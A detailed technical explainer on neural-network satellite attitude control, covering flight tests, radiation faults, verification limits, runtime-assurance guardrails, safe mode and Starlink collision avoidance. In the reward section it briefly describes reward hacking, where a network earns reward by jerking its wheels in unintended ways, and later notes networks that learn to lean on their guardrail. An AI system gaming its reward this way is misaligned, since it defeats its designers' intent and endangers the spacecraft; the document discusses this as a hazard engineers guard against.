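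Random variation covers only the quantities that somebody thought to vary. InnoCube's wheel delays suggest that a network can also handle some surprises outside that range, but these surprises were mild, since the delays ended by themselves within about 20 seconds. In one December test, the satellite was already rotating at about six degrees per second when its wheels failed to respond, and it still settled on its target 58 seconds after the turn began.

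### When the reward leaves out a hazard

Training improves whatever the reward formula measures, so it doesn't teach a network to avoid a danger that the formula leaves out. The Würzburg team ran into this problem before its first test. Shortly after the satellite's deployment, the project limited rotation to 20 degrees per second on each axis, because a faster spin could strain the flexible antennas. The existing network had trained without this limit and might have exceeded it on long turns.

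The team retrained the network with a penalty for rotating faster than ten degrees per second. The team then needed a second penalty, for abrupt changes of command, because the network might otherwise earn reward by jerking the wheels from one extreme to the other. Researchers call it reward hacking when a network earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

A reward can also fail to account for hazards that develop slowly. In the Würzburg training, each second of delay reduced the weight of a future reward by 5 per cent, so a reward one minute ahead counted for less than a twentieth of an immediate one. The final training runs lasted only 100 seconds each, too short for the hours-long build-up of wheel momentum that preceded Hitomi's break-up. Djebko and colleagues had trained a second network to remove momentum from the wheels with magnetic torquers. It did not fly in these tests,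 but they plan to try it in longer experiments.

Whitney and Melville's reward, with its six-month runs, covers slow failures, but only those it penalizes, an empty battery and saturated wheels. Unloading the wheels uses thrusters, and the reward has no penalty for using propellant. Unless the simulator also treats an empty tank as a failure, a network that unloads its wheels ten times too often can score as well as one that unloads them only when necessary.

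### Late commands

A correct command can do harm if it arrives late. If a satellite rotates at ten degrees per second and its controller acts on a measurement that is one second old, the satellite has already turned ten degrees past the measured position. The controller then brakes too late, overshoots and has to correct again, and the repeated overshoots can grow into an oscillation.

InnoCube's 38-millisecond calculation fits easily into a one-second cycle, but larger networks on older chips may take too long. Computers built for space are usually much slower than those on the ground, so Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) timed several learned controllers on both ordinary and radiation-tolerant processors in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*. They also timed the safety filters that check each command, since these take up part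 of the cycle too.

A network can also send commands too often. The American network at first sent new waypoints before the satellite had settled from the previous turn, so the satellite had no time to reach each waypoint, even if each one was sensible by itself.

### Radiation in the network's memory

Charged particles in orbit can change a frozen network by flipping a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back, which engineers call a single-event upset. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) estimates 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ upsets per storage element per day in geostationary orbit behind 2.5 millimetres of aluminium. The Würzburg wheel controller would occupy about 354,000 bits at 32 bits per number, so at that rate one bit would flip roughly every ten days. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate is for one type of circuit and InnoCube flies in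 a much lower orbit. A 15-minute experiment would have about a one in a thousand chance of an upset, so short flight tests reveal almost nothing about this hazard.

Laboratories can speed the process up with particle beams. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) reports a test of a spiking neural network, a type whose neurons exchange brief pulses, at a neutron source called ChipIR. The beam flipped 492 of the network's memory bits, about one every 46 seconds. The network was using only 4 per cent of that memory, so a bit in use flipped about every 20 minutes. These intervals don't predict how often bits would flip on a satellite, because the beam is far more intense than natural radiation and most of the damage in orbit comes from protons and heavier particles.

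The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the least significant bit of the number 0.5 gives 0.50000006, a change too small to affect any controller. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Machine Learning in Space* (2024) covers 19,800 simulated flips in three image-processing networks and finds that most single flips had a negligible effect. For one type of flip, damage to the first and last layers mattered more than damage to the middle ones. That could be a problem for small controllers such as the Würzburg network, which has a quarter of its numbers in its first and last layers.

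Harmful bit flips are rare but still a concern, because a single one can be enough to cause errors. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) describes a test that emulated a real satellite's payload computer and flipped each bit of an image-recognition program in turn. In one task, flipping a single critical bit could make the program miss objects or misidentify them.

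How long an error lasts also matters for a controller. Suppose an upset corrupts one calculation, and InnoCube's network commands the maximum permitted torque about the satellite's long axis for one second. Based on the published figures, this would add about 3.5 degrees per second of rotation, which the next commands could remove. If the upset instead corrupts a stored weight, the network may repeat the wrong command every second, and the satellite would then pass its limit of 20 degrees per second in about six seconds.

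Engineers have several defences, and *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) lists a weakness in each. Error-correcting codes can repair only a limited number of wrong bits. Errors can take effect between regular memory checks. A timer that restarts a stalled processor does not catch one that runs normally but produces wrong answers. Running several copies and taking a vote uses more power and fails if one fault affects all the copies.

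Strikes that flip several neighbouring bits make the first of these gaps more important. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) assumes in its simulations that a third of all strikes do this. Protection can also need fewer resources than full duplication. Gava et al. (2023) exposed a small image network on two types of microcontroller to neutrons, and reduced the number of critical faults by limiting how many of the processor's registers the program used. With this limit, the program took 32 per cent longer to run.

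These experiments measured memory errors or wrong classifications. None measured how a flipped bit in a controller changes a satellite's motion, so the six-second figure is a calculation that still needs testing.

### What the ground tests caught

Traditional spacecraft tests often feed recorded data into the software and check that it runs. These tests cannot expose a bad controller, because in flight each command changes the data the controller receives next. Hobbs and colleagues therefore used closed-loop tests at every stage, gradually replacing simulated parts with real ones.

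| Stage | What is real | Tests | Problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Only the network | Thousands | Used to search for rare failures and improve the design |
| More detailed simulation | Only the network | Number not given | None named |
| Processor in the loop | Flight processor | 10 | Error in the waypoint calculation; commands too frequent |
| Hardware in the loop | Processor, attitude control board and reaction wheels | 8 | None named |
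| Flight | Everything | Part of one orbit | Pointing requirement missed from about 1,250 seconds |

Ten processor tests exposed two problems that thousands of simple simulations had missed: the waypoint error and the command rate. More runs of the same simulator would probably not have helped, because both problems involved how the network worked with the rest of the spacecraft, and the simple model left out most of that interaction.

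The team skipped an optional stage in which robot arms or low-friction platforms imitate a satellite's motion in a laboratory. This stage is most useful for testing cameras and other sensors, which the team's network did not use. Stewart and colleagues used such a platform, a granite table on which Astrobee floats on a cushion of air. The table allows motion in only one plane, so the space station was the first place where their network controlled the real robot in all directions.

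Simulation is more productive when a program searches for failures instead of drawing conditions at random. In adaptive stress testing, a search program learns which series of disturbances is most likely to end in failure. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The failures it found involved more probable disturbances than those found by other search methods. Hobbs and colleagues used this kind of search on their simple simulator. A search that finds no failures is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that none exist.

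### Why proof reaches only small cases

Mathematical verification tools can prove statements about a network, for example that no attitude error below one degree leads to full torque. Such a proof must cover every input in a range at once. In a common type of network, each neuron is either off or on, and each pattern gives a different formula. A network with 192 neurons, as many as the Würzburg controller has in its hidden layers, has up to 2¹⁹² patterns, a 58-digit number. The tools rule out most patterns quickly or replace groups of them with cautious estimates, but the computation required still grows steeply with the size of the network and of the input range.

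The control loop adds a second difficulty because, as Julian and colleagues point out, a proof about single inputs doesn't cover what happens over many steps. To cover a whole turn, a tool must calculate every state the satellite could be in after one second, use all of them as the starting point for the next second, and so on. Each step must slightly overestimate the range of states so that it doesn't miss any. If this enlarged the range by 5 per cent per step, the range would be about 130 times too wide after 100 seconds, roughly the length of one slow InnoCube turn. It would then include so many states the satellite could never reach that the proof could no longer rule out a failure.

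Spacecraft standards have only begun to address how to verify neural networks. Engineers usually check safety-critical code by tracing each requirement to particular lines and running tests until every branch of the program has executed. That method does not work for a network like the Würzburg one, which performs the same sequence of multiplications for every input. A single test executes the whole network but gives almost no evidence of how it will behave on the next input.

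The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which sets common engineering standards for European space projects, published a non-binding handbook on machine learning in 2024. Djebko and colleagues followed two of its recommendations. The first was to analyse systematically how the system could fail and how serious each failure would be. For InnoCube, this analysis identified excessive spin as the main danger, whether caused by a faulty controller, by switching off wheels that still held momentum, or by wrong commands to the magnetic torquers. The second was to add a separate set of rules that switches the controller off before the satellite reaches a dangerous state. Both measures are meant to limit the consequences if the network is wrong. This seems sensible as long as nobody can prove that a network is right, but it works only for dangers that the analysis has identified.

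### How much a clean test record proves

Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap": operators will not trust these systems without more testing, and they will not allow much testing without trust. Simple statistics show how wide the gap is. If a controller fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure probability still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

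p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n. Eight clean trials, the number of hardware tests before the American flight, would rule out only failure probabilities above about 31 per cent. Djebko and colleagues describe in detail 15 turns made by the final Würzburg network, all of them successful, which gives a bound of about 18 per cent. The true failure rates may be far lower, but there were too few tests to show it.

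Routine service needs much stronger evidence. A satellite that turns 20 times a day makes 7,300 turns a year. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it will average less than one failed turn a year, its operator would need about 22,000 turns without a failure.

A simulator can run that many tests overnight, but the result then applies only to the simulated satellite. The formula also assumes that the controller stays the same. If engineers retrain the network after a failure, or send it regular updates from the ground, as Hobbs and colleagues expect in future, the count strictly starts again at zero. In practice, the earlier tests still provide some evidence about the changed network, but there is no agreed way to measure how much.

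A fleet could collect real trials quickly, since a hundred satellites with the same network would complete 22,000 turns in eleven days. But the formula requires independent trials under the conditions of later use, and trials from identical satellites in similar orbits during the same eleven days fall far short of that. The satellites might all miss a condition that arises only once a year, such as an unusual angle of the Sun or a strong solar storm, and then all meet it in the same week.

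## Guardrails, watchdogs and safe mode

Engineers can prove a neural network's steering safe only in simple cases. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes one such proof from STARS, an AFRL research programme on satellite servicing. It showed that a spacecraft docking under a network's control would always reach its target and never hit it too fast, but it covered only motion in a plane. Runtime assurance avoids the need for such a proof by using a separate, simpler mechanism, called a guardrail, to check the network's commands during flight and change or block unsafe ones. The network may act only while the guardrail could still bring the spacecraft to safety on its own.

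Engineers then have to verify the guardrail instead of the network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers don't have to repeat this work after retraining the network, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the network arrives at its commands. They also warn that having a guardrail doesn't justify flying a controller that nobody has confidence in.

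Guardrails have worked in aircraft, with a human as the controller. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fainted during a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A guardrail called Auto GCAS calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

### Which commands a guardrail lets through

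A guardrail must keep a spacecraft in its safe set, the set of states from which it can still avoid breaking a rule such as "do not hit the target". Checking only whether the craft has broken the rule is not enough. A craft ten metres from its target has not broken it, but if the craft is moving too fast to stop, a collision is already certain.

Suppose a craft approaches a docking target in a straight line at 1 m/s and can brake at no more than 0.01 m/s². It needs v²/(2a) = 1/0.02 = 50 metres to stop. Its safety margin is

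h(x) = d − v²/(2a),

where x is the state of the craft (here its distance d from the target and its closing speed v) and a is its maximum braking. The craft can still stop in time as long as h(x) is at least 0. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues uses essentially the same function for a spacecraft moving in a straight line.

To keep the margin from falling below zero, the guardrail permits only commands that satisfy

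dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a function that equals zero when the margin is zero and grows with it. The craft may use up a large margin quickly, but it may not lose any more once the margin reaches zero. A function h is a control barrier function if the thrusters can always carry out at least one command that satisfies this condition.

The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a fixed positive number. Let u be the commanded acceleration towards the target, so that a negative u means braking. For this craft, dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a), and the condition becomes

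u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

Of the commands that meet this condition and that the thrusters can produce, the guardrail selects the one closest to the request, which is the u that minimizes (u − u_requested)². The table shows the result for a closing speed of 1 m/s, γ = 0.02 per second, and a requested acceleration of 0.005 m/s² from the network.

| Distance | Margin h | Permitted commands | Command after the guardrail |
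|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 150 m | All | Accelerate at 0.005 m/s², as requested |
| 100 m | 50 m | Coast or brake | Coast |
| 75 m | 25 m | Brake at 0.005 m/s² or harder | Brake at 0.005 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 m | Brake at 0.01 m/s² | Brake at 0.01 m/s² |

With a higher γ, the guardrail intervenes later and more abruptly. At γ = 0.1 per second, the craft would coast until it was 60 metres from the target instead of 100.

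Command delays also increase the stopping distance. If a command takes effect ten seconds late, the craft travels another 10 metres before it starts braking, so it needs 60 metres to stop, and every distance in the table grows by 10 metres. If the guardrail commanded full braking only at 50 metres, the craft would hit the target at about 0.45 m/s.

Docking ends in contact, so the speed limit can't require a complete stop. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) allows 0.2 m/s at contact, plus about 0.4 m/s for every 100 metres of distance.

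### Four designs

The guardrail in the table is a filter, which changes a command only as much as safety requires. A switching guardrail instead discards the unsafe command and hands control to a backup controller. Both types need a monitor to detect danger. An explicit monitor evaluates a formula such as h. A predictive monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and checks whether the craft would stay safe. This helps when the motion is too complicated for a formula.

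Dunlap and colleagues tested all four combinations in a simulated docking. A 12-kilogram craft started almost ten kilometres from its target under an aggressive controller that ignored the speed limits. All four guardrails enforced the limits. Filtering with a formula took 3.25 times as long to compute as switching with a formula, predictive switching took 11 times as long, and predictive filtering took 13 times as long. Predictive switching also "chattered", jumping back and forth between the two controllers, which can wear out thrusters and other actuators. Dunlap and colleagues recommend filtering for real operations if the onboard computer is fast enough.

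Their predictive monitors looked only five seconds ahead. That was enough for their speed limits, but the craft in the worked example takes 100 seconds to stop. A monitor that simulated only the first five seconds of braking would not predict a collision until the craft was less than five metres from the target. Looking further ahead takes more computing and gives small errors in the starting state more time to grow.

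A guardrail's options also depend on which commands it can access. The network on the AFRL flight issued waypoints rather than wheel commands. In their account of the flight, Hobbs and colleagues explain that a guardrail at that level can only switch to a backup or adjust the target it gives the network. Such guardrails tend to intervene earlier than necessary and cannot directly limit torque or rotation rate.

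### The watchdog on the American flight

A watchdog estimates how well a controller is performing and raises an alarm when performance is likely to drop. The American satellite's watchdog, BetterNet, is a statistical model that uses the activity of neurons inside the network to estimate the probability of meeting both the pointing and the Sun requirements. Engineers fitted it to simulated flights.

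On the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. That gave nearly six minutes' warning, long enough for a backup controller to take over. In practice, an alarm would go off only once the predicted performance fell below a set threshold, and a lower threshold would have delayed the warning.

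This result is promising, but it comes from a single event that was fairly easy to predict, because the cause was the approaching Sun, whose position conventional software can calculate years ahead. BetterNet would be more valuable if it could also predict failures without such an obvious cause. Its outlier score is meant to flag situations unlike those in its simulations, but the score stayed low throughout, so the flight did not test whether it rises when it should. The account also doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

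The watchdog and the guardrails ran only in what AFRL calls "shadow mode", so they could not act. This is a sensible first step, because a mistake in the guardrail cannot harm the satellite. Engineers can also see when a guardrail would have intervened needlessly, but not whether an intervention would have worked, since the satellite never carried one out. Hobbs and colleagues left the guardrail results to a later paper, which does not seem to have appeared by late 2026.

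InnoCube's monitor could switch the network off. According to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, it would then have left the wheels without commands and cut their power after a delay. Operators would have had to reset the system. The monitor never intervened in the reported experiments, so neither flight shows a guardrail protecting a satellite from a failure of its neural network.

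### Fault protection and safe mode

Spacecraft had automatic protection long before they carried neural networks. Engineers call it fault detection, isolation and recovery. Detection compares readings with fixed limits or expected values. Isolation identifies the faulty part. Recovery carries out a prepared response, such as restarting the part or switching to a spare.

Isolating a fault requires several readings. On InnoCube, a jump in a reaction wheel's measured speed could mean that the wheel had changed speed or that its sensor was wrong. The Würzburg team told the two apart by comparing the measured speed with the commands and with the satellite's motion. When the available readings fit several faults equally well, a program cited in *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) chooses manoeuvres that will tell the faults apart without endangering the craft. In tests on a free-floating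 simulator, the program found faults faster than one that only waited for more data.

Classical fault protection usually reacts after something has gone wrong, while a guardrail checks a command before the spacecraft carries it out. A satellite needs both, because a guardrail can't prevent a reaction wheel from breaking.

If recovery fails or the software can't identify the fault, the spacecraft usually enters safe mode, switching off everything it does not need and turning its solar panels towards the Sun. STARS's engineers regard this as a basic form of runtime assurance.

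A safe mode should depend as little as possible on whatever may have failed. Hitomi's safe mode used the faulty thruster table, although it did not rely on the false attitude estimate. Otter 24C's fault protection switched off the radio that operators needed to undo the mistake. If a neural network controls a satellite, safe mode should run without the network and always turn the radio back on. It should also stay in force until operators have found the cause, or the satellite may return control to the same faulty network.

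Even then, safe mode can leave a craft at risk of collision. A craft 60 metres from a docking target and approaching at 1 m/s will hit it a minute later if it only turns its panels to the Sun. STARS therefore included a rule that a craft near another must follow a path that would not lead to a collision even if its thrusters failed. Certain elliptical paths around the target meet this rule and use no propellant. A satellite in safe mode may also stop avoiding other objects, which is a much larger problem when many satellites enter safe mode together.

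Waiting for instructions can also take up much of a mission's useful life. Touma and colleagues study a possible battery-powered lander on Jupiter's moon Europa that could communicate with Earth for only about 40 of every 85 hours. If it entered safe mode at the wrong moment, it might use up nearly two days of battery life before anyone could help. In low Earth orbit, the wait usually lasts only hours.

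Dunlap and colleagues propose a series of backups so that a spacecraft seldom has to enter safe mode. Plan A is the ordinary controller. Plan B is a guardrail that corrects individual commands and returns control immediately. Plan C takes the craft to one of the safe elliptical paths and holds it there until a set condition is met, and Plan D is safe mode.

### How guardrails fail

A guardrail's mathematical guarantee of safety holds only if its assumptions are true, and the most dangerous assumption is that its measurements are right. When DART hit its target, its navigation data showed it 130 metres from the target and moving away. With these data, the docking formula would have given a margin of 130 metres, and the guardrail would have permitted every command.

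Engineers can allow for measurement errors by assuming the worst case. If the distance may be wrong by 5 metres and the speed by 0.1 m/s, the craft in the worked example must start braking at about 77 metres instead of 60. This margin helps only if the errors stay within those limits. DART's measured speed was wrong by 1.8 m/s, so an independent sensor is the better protection.

A guardrail should also check its own inputs. Auto GCAS will not act if a system it relies on has failed, because a false attitude reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This is reasonable when a pilot can take over, but a satellite has nobody on board, so a guardrail that loses its sensors should switch to a safe mode that doesn't need them.

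A guardrail also gives no protection against hazards that its designers left out. The docking formula contains only distance and speed, so it would permit a craft to spin until its solar panels struck the target. The STARS rules came from a systematic analysis of hazards, and Hobbs and colleagues list eleven rules, including limits on temperature, battery charge, rotation rate and propellant use. Even a long list will omit any danger that nobody thought of or knew about in time. The Würzburg project, for example, set its limit on rotation only after InnoCube was in orbit, so a guardrail finished before launch could have allowed the satellite to spin too fast.

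Each added rule may also conflict with another. Suppose the docking craft is 60 metres from its target and must slow down by 1 m/s to stop, but its propellant limit lets it slow down by only 0.5 m/s. It can't stop before the target without breaking that limit. If the propellant limit takes priority, the craft hits the target at 0.5 m/s with propellant still in its tank. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which limits a craft may break when it can't keep them all. In the STARS prototype, operators can change the order of priority by dragging tiles on a screen. They can also change the limits or turn them off. This is useful when a mission changes, but a hurried operator could put the propellant limit above collision avoidance.

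The backup itself may be faulty, and because it rarely runs, the fault can stay hidden for years. On 20 December 1998, NASA's NEAR probe fired its main engine to begin its approach to the asteroid Eros. The engine started normally, but the sideways acceleration exceeded a safety threshold that engineers had set too low, so the software aborted the burn even though nothing was wrong with the spacecraft. The abort script lacked a command, and the team had not fully tested it, according to NASA Office of Logic Design's *NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of 1998* (2004). Within a minute the probe began to turn in unplanned ways, and controllers lost contact for 27 hours. The probe narrowly survived, but its arrival was put back 13 months and it had little or no spare fuel, according to *The NEAR Rendezvous*.

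Needless interventions are hard to avoid because a guardrail makes so many checks. A guardrail that checks once per second and raises one false alarm per million checks would intervene needlessly about 32 times a year. A filter might only change a command slightly each time, but 32 switches to safe mode a year would ruin many missions. Engineers can set looser limits to reduce false alarms, but the guardrail will then miss more real dangers.

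Because of this problem, the developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot expected that a single false pull-up would make pilots turn the system off. To decide when the system should intervene, researchers had test pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they decided that the system should intervene no earlier than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Satellite operators have no comparable instinct to measure, but they have a similar reason to turn off protection that keeps interrupting their work.

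A guardrail can also make the network it checks less safe. In STARS, engineers trained some networks with a guardrail in place. Unless the reward penalized each intervention, these networks came to rely on the guardrail in risky situations instead of learning to behave safely themselves. The guardrail then becomes part of the normal control system, and if it fails, the satellite depends on a network that hasn't learned to avoid danger.

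### A proposal to check every onboard decision

In *Glass Box at Orbit*, Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026) want to extend guardrails from steering to every decision an AI makes on board. They are concerned that a small satellite may be out of contact for 86 minutes of a 96-minute orbit, and that future data centres in orbit may run for weeks without supervision.

The proposed system, Glass Box, checks each action against limits on spare power, temperature, collision probability, battery charge, radiation and the AI's confidence in its own output. If an action violates a limit, the system blocks it or replaces it with a safe default, depending on how serious the violation is. Seven further rules cover sequences of events. One keeps the satellite in safe mode until somebody confirms that it has recovered. Glass Box also logs each decision, which would help operators and investigators.

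Barma and colleagues acknowledge that all their results come from design and analysis, and that the satellite exists only in simulation. They used model-checking software to verify the seven rules against the six limits. This check can expose contradictions in the rules, but it cannot show that the rules suit a real satellite.

The worked example for Glass Box suggests that its safeguards can fail. A satellite is three minutes from entering the Earth's shadow, with its battery at 31 per cent, when its AI asks to analyse images for wildfires. The solar panels are producing 4.20 watts and the analysis would raise consumption to 4.22 watts, so Glass Box postpones it by six minutes to a sunny period "post-eclipse". But the satellite would then be only three minutes into the shadow, which can last about 35 minutes at this altitude.

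A more serious problem with the power limit is that it requires the solar panels to produce at least half a watt more than the satellite is using. In shadow they produce nothing, so every action fails the test, including the safe default meant to replace rejected actions. A workable limit would have to count the energy in the battery and predict how much of it the satellite needs before it returns to sunlight.

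Each approved action also receives a score between 0 and 1, which is meant to explain the decision to operators. The score is the sum of the weights of the limits that the action satisfies. An action must satisfy all six limits to be approved, so every approved action scores exactly 1 and operators learn nothing from the score.

Barma and colleagues also claim that the time the checks take does not depend on the size of the AI model. This is true of the comparisons, but to measure the AI's confidence, the satellite has to run the model 20 times with random parts switched off. On InnoCube, where one run takes 38 milliseconds, the 20 runs would take up about three-quarters of every one-second control cycle.

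None of the six limits covers rotation, so Glass Box might not stop a command that spun a satellite apart. Five of them also depend on the same digital twin, an onboard simulation that estimates the satellite's orbit, power and temperature. If the twin overestimated the battery charge, the AI would plan with the wrong value and Glass Box would approve the plan using the same value. A useful early test would be to give the twin a slightly false battery reading and see whether any of the checks detected it.

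## How satellites avoid collisions automatically, and how that fails

A guardrail mostly checks commands against the spacecraft's own measurements. Collision avoidance depends much more on predictions from tracking networks and other operators, because a satellite usually can't detect an object that might hit it a day or more later. Most of the documented problems so far have come from bad predictions and poor coordination between operators.

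### From tracking data to a new orbit

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. NASA's collision avoidance handbook (2026) divides the response into screening, risk assessment and mitigation.

Collision avoidance starts with US military radars and telescopes, which track objects larger than about ten centimetres in low Earth orbit. Most of these sensors are also used for other work, so they can't always take extra measurements of a worrying object. Operators of active satellites can add an ephemeris, a table of a satellite's predicted positions, which can include planned manoeuvres that radar can't reveal in advance.

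A US Space Force unit, the 19th Space Defense Squadron, compares these predictions one to three times a day. Its software moves an imaginary ellipsoid along each satellite's path and flags every object that enters it. The squadron then posts a conjunction data message on the website Space-Track, with the expected positions of both objects and their uncertainties. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) reports in *Collision avoidance* that the squadron generated about 600,000 messages a day in 2023, three times as many as in 2020.

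Next, the operator calculates the probability of a collision. If this is above 1 in 10,000 at the last moment the satellite can act, NASA recommends a burn that reduces it at least thirtyfold. An early burn can be small because its effect grows with time. Changing a satellite's speed by one centimetre per second along its path shifts its later position by roughly three times the speed change multiplied by the elapsed time. That is about 2.6 kilometres after a day, but only 540 metres after five hours. Waiting can make a burn unnecessary, however, because new tracking data usually show that the conjunction is harmless.

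Finally, the operator should publish a new ephemeris so that others can check the changed path against their own plans. NASA warns that delays add up. If an operator submits an ephemeris at noon that starts at the previous midnight, and screening takes eight hours and analysis takes two, the data are 22 hours old before anyone acts on them.

At many organisations, computers screen for possible collisions, do the calculations and design the manoeuvre, but an on-call analyst decides whether the satellite should move, according to DLR. Starlink automates that decision too. SpaceX told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in August 2021 that its satellites evaluate risks and plan manoeuvres without human input, while people keep an oversight role, The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* reports. SpaceX's *Stargaze* states that the company publishes new Starlink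 ephemerides every hour.

### How poor data can hide a collision

Two satellites on crossing orbits can pass each other in a fraction of a second, during which both paths are practically straight. Then only the miss distance in the plane perpendicular to their relative motion matters. Let x and y be the predicted miss distances along the two axes of this plane, sx and sy the standard deviations of the satellites' combined position uncertainty along those axes, and R the sum of the satellites' radii.

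The objects collide if the true miss distance is smaller than R. The chance of this is roughly the probability density at the predicted position, 1/(2π·sx·sy) × exp(−½(x²/sx² + y²/sy²)), multiplied by the area of a disc of radius R, which is πR². This gives

P ≈ R²/(2·sx·sy) × exp(−½(x²/sx² + y²/sy²)).

The approximation works as long as R is smaller than both uncertainties. With R = 10 metres, sx = 200 metres, sy = 50 metres, x = 300 metres and y = 0, the result is 0.005 × 0.325, or about 0.0016, which is 16 times NASA's threshold.

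The table keeps the predicted miss distance at 300 metres and changes only the quality of the data. It compares the resulting collision probabilities with NASA's threshold and with the much stricter threshold of 3 in 10 million that SpaceX (2026) reported to the FCC in July.

| sx and sy | Collision probability | Manoeuvre at 1 in 10,000? | Manoeuvre at 3 in 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m and 12.5 m | About 1 in a billion | No | No |
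| 200 m and 50 m | 1 in 600 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 km and 500 m | 1 in 20,000 | No | Yes |
| 20 km and 5 km | 1 in 2 million | No | Yes |
| 40 km and 10 km | 1 in 8 million | No | No |

In the first row, the probability is low because precise data show that the objects will miss each other. In the last rows, it is low because the objects could be almost anywhere in a region many kilometres across, so very little of it falls on a disc ten metres in radius. Specialists call this probability dilution. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) describes it as a paradox, since worse data seem to make a satellite safer.

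Even a predicted direct hit, with x and y both zero, gives a collision probability of only 1 in 2 million when the uncertainties are 20 and 5 kilometres. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) points out that an operator with data this poor will therefore always calculate that the satellite is safe, whether it is or not. Hejduk, Snow and Newman also warn of a false sense of safety in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*.

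If the stated uncertainties are realistic, only about one in two million such conjunctions will end in a collision, and a manoeuvre based on such imprecise data would hardly reduce the risk. But a simple threshold rule does nothing whenever the probability is low, which is right if the data are good but not if they are poor and more tracking is needed. NASA therefore tells operators to check first whether the data are good enough to act on. In most cases, for example, they should not rely on a prediction that covers a longer period than the measurements behind it.

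A strict threshold gives some protection against dilution. In the example, NASA's threshold stops triggering a manoeuvre once the uncertainties are about seven times larger, while SpaceX's stricter threshold keeps triggering one until they are about 130 times larger. SpaceX also applies criteria based only on miss distance, which dilution does not affect.

Understated uncertainties are dangerous too. Suppose the true uncertainties are 200 and 50 metres, but the data give them as 50 and 12.5 metres. The software then calculates a risk of 1 in a billion when the real risk is 1 in 600.

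### What Starlink's manoeuvre counts show

SpaceX reports Starlink's avoidance manoeuvres to the FCC every six months. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gives the figure for the second half of 2024, and Bela's *The Chinese satellites SpaceX says were on collision course with Starlink* gives the one for June to November 2025.

| Period | Avoidance manoeuvres |
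|---|---|
| June to November 2024 | 50,666 |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 144,404 |
| June to November 2025 | 148,696 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 207,152 |

The last two half-year periods total 355,848 manoeuvres, or about 975 a day. Ten satellites belonging to other operators caused 13,541 of the manoeuvres in the latest period. The Chinese satellite Honghu-2 alone caused 1,740, up from 1,143 in the half-year before.

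The number of avoidance manoeuvres is a poor measure of how dangerous the orbits have become, because it also depends on the collision probability at which satellites manoeuvre. De Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* points out that SpaceX had also lowered this threshold when the count nearly tripled in early 2025. In 2021 SpaceX cited a threshold of 1 in 100,000. According to the formula, lowering that to 3 in 10 million would trigger about 1.6 times as many manoeuvres in the same traffic with uncertainties of 200 and 50 metres, and about 3.2 times as many with uncertainties ten times larger.

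The latest rise, of 39 per cent, is easier to interpret because the threshold was already 3 in 10 million in the previous period, according to Altagrove, which reposted a trade report on that filing. More satellites in the fleet and around it probably explain much of the increase. But even this comparison is uncertain, because SpaceX does not say how many manoeuvres its miss-distance criteria cause or when it introduced them.

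A large fleet needs a stricter threshold than a single satellite because small risks add up. If Starlink had ignored 355,848 conjunctions that each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of collision, it could have expected three or four collisions that year. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics, estimates in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* that each manoeuvre still leaves about a one in a million chance of collision. He expects Starlink to reach a total of one million manoeuvres as early as June 2027.

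Lewis's figure seems high for the current rules, since a remaining risk of one in a million would trigger another manoeuvre. If each manoeuvre left a risk of 3 in 10 million, the most the threshold allows, the fleet would have about a one in ten chance of a collision per year, or about one in a hundred if each left a tenth of that risk. The total risk still grows with the number of conjunctions, as Lewis says. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international association for space safety, adds in the same article that nobody can predict air drag well, so satellites often use fuel "dodging ghosts".

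### Missing data and unannounced manoeuvres

In the six months to May 2026, SpaceX recorded 22 events in which a Starlink satellite did not reduce the risk of a collision as planned. SpaceX itself attributed all of them to causes outside its system.

| Cause | Events |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites without enough screening or predictions | 5 |
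| Outage of Space-Track, so that a warning came too late | 3 |
| Inaccurate ephemeris from the other operator | 1 |
| No ephemeris from a manoeuvring Russian satellite | 1 |

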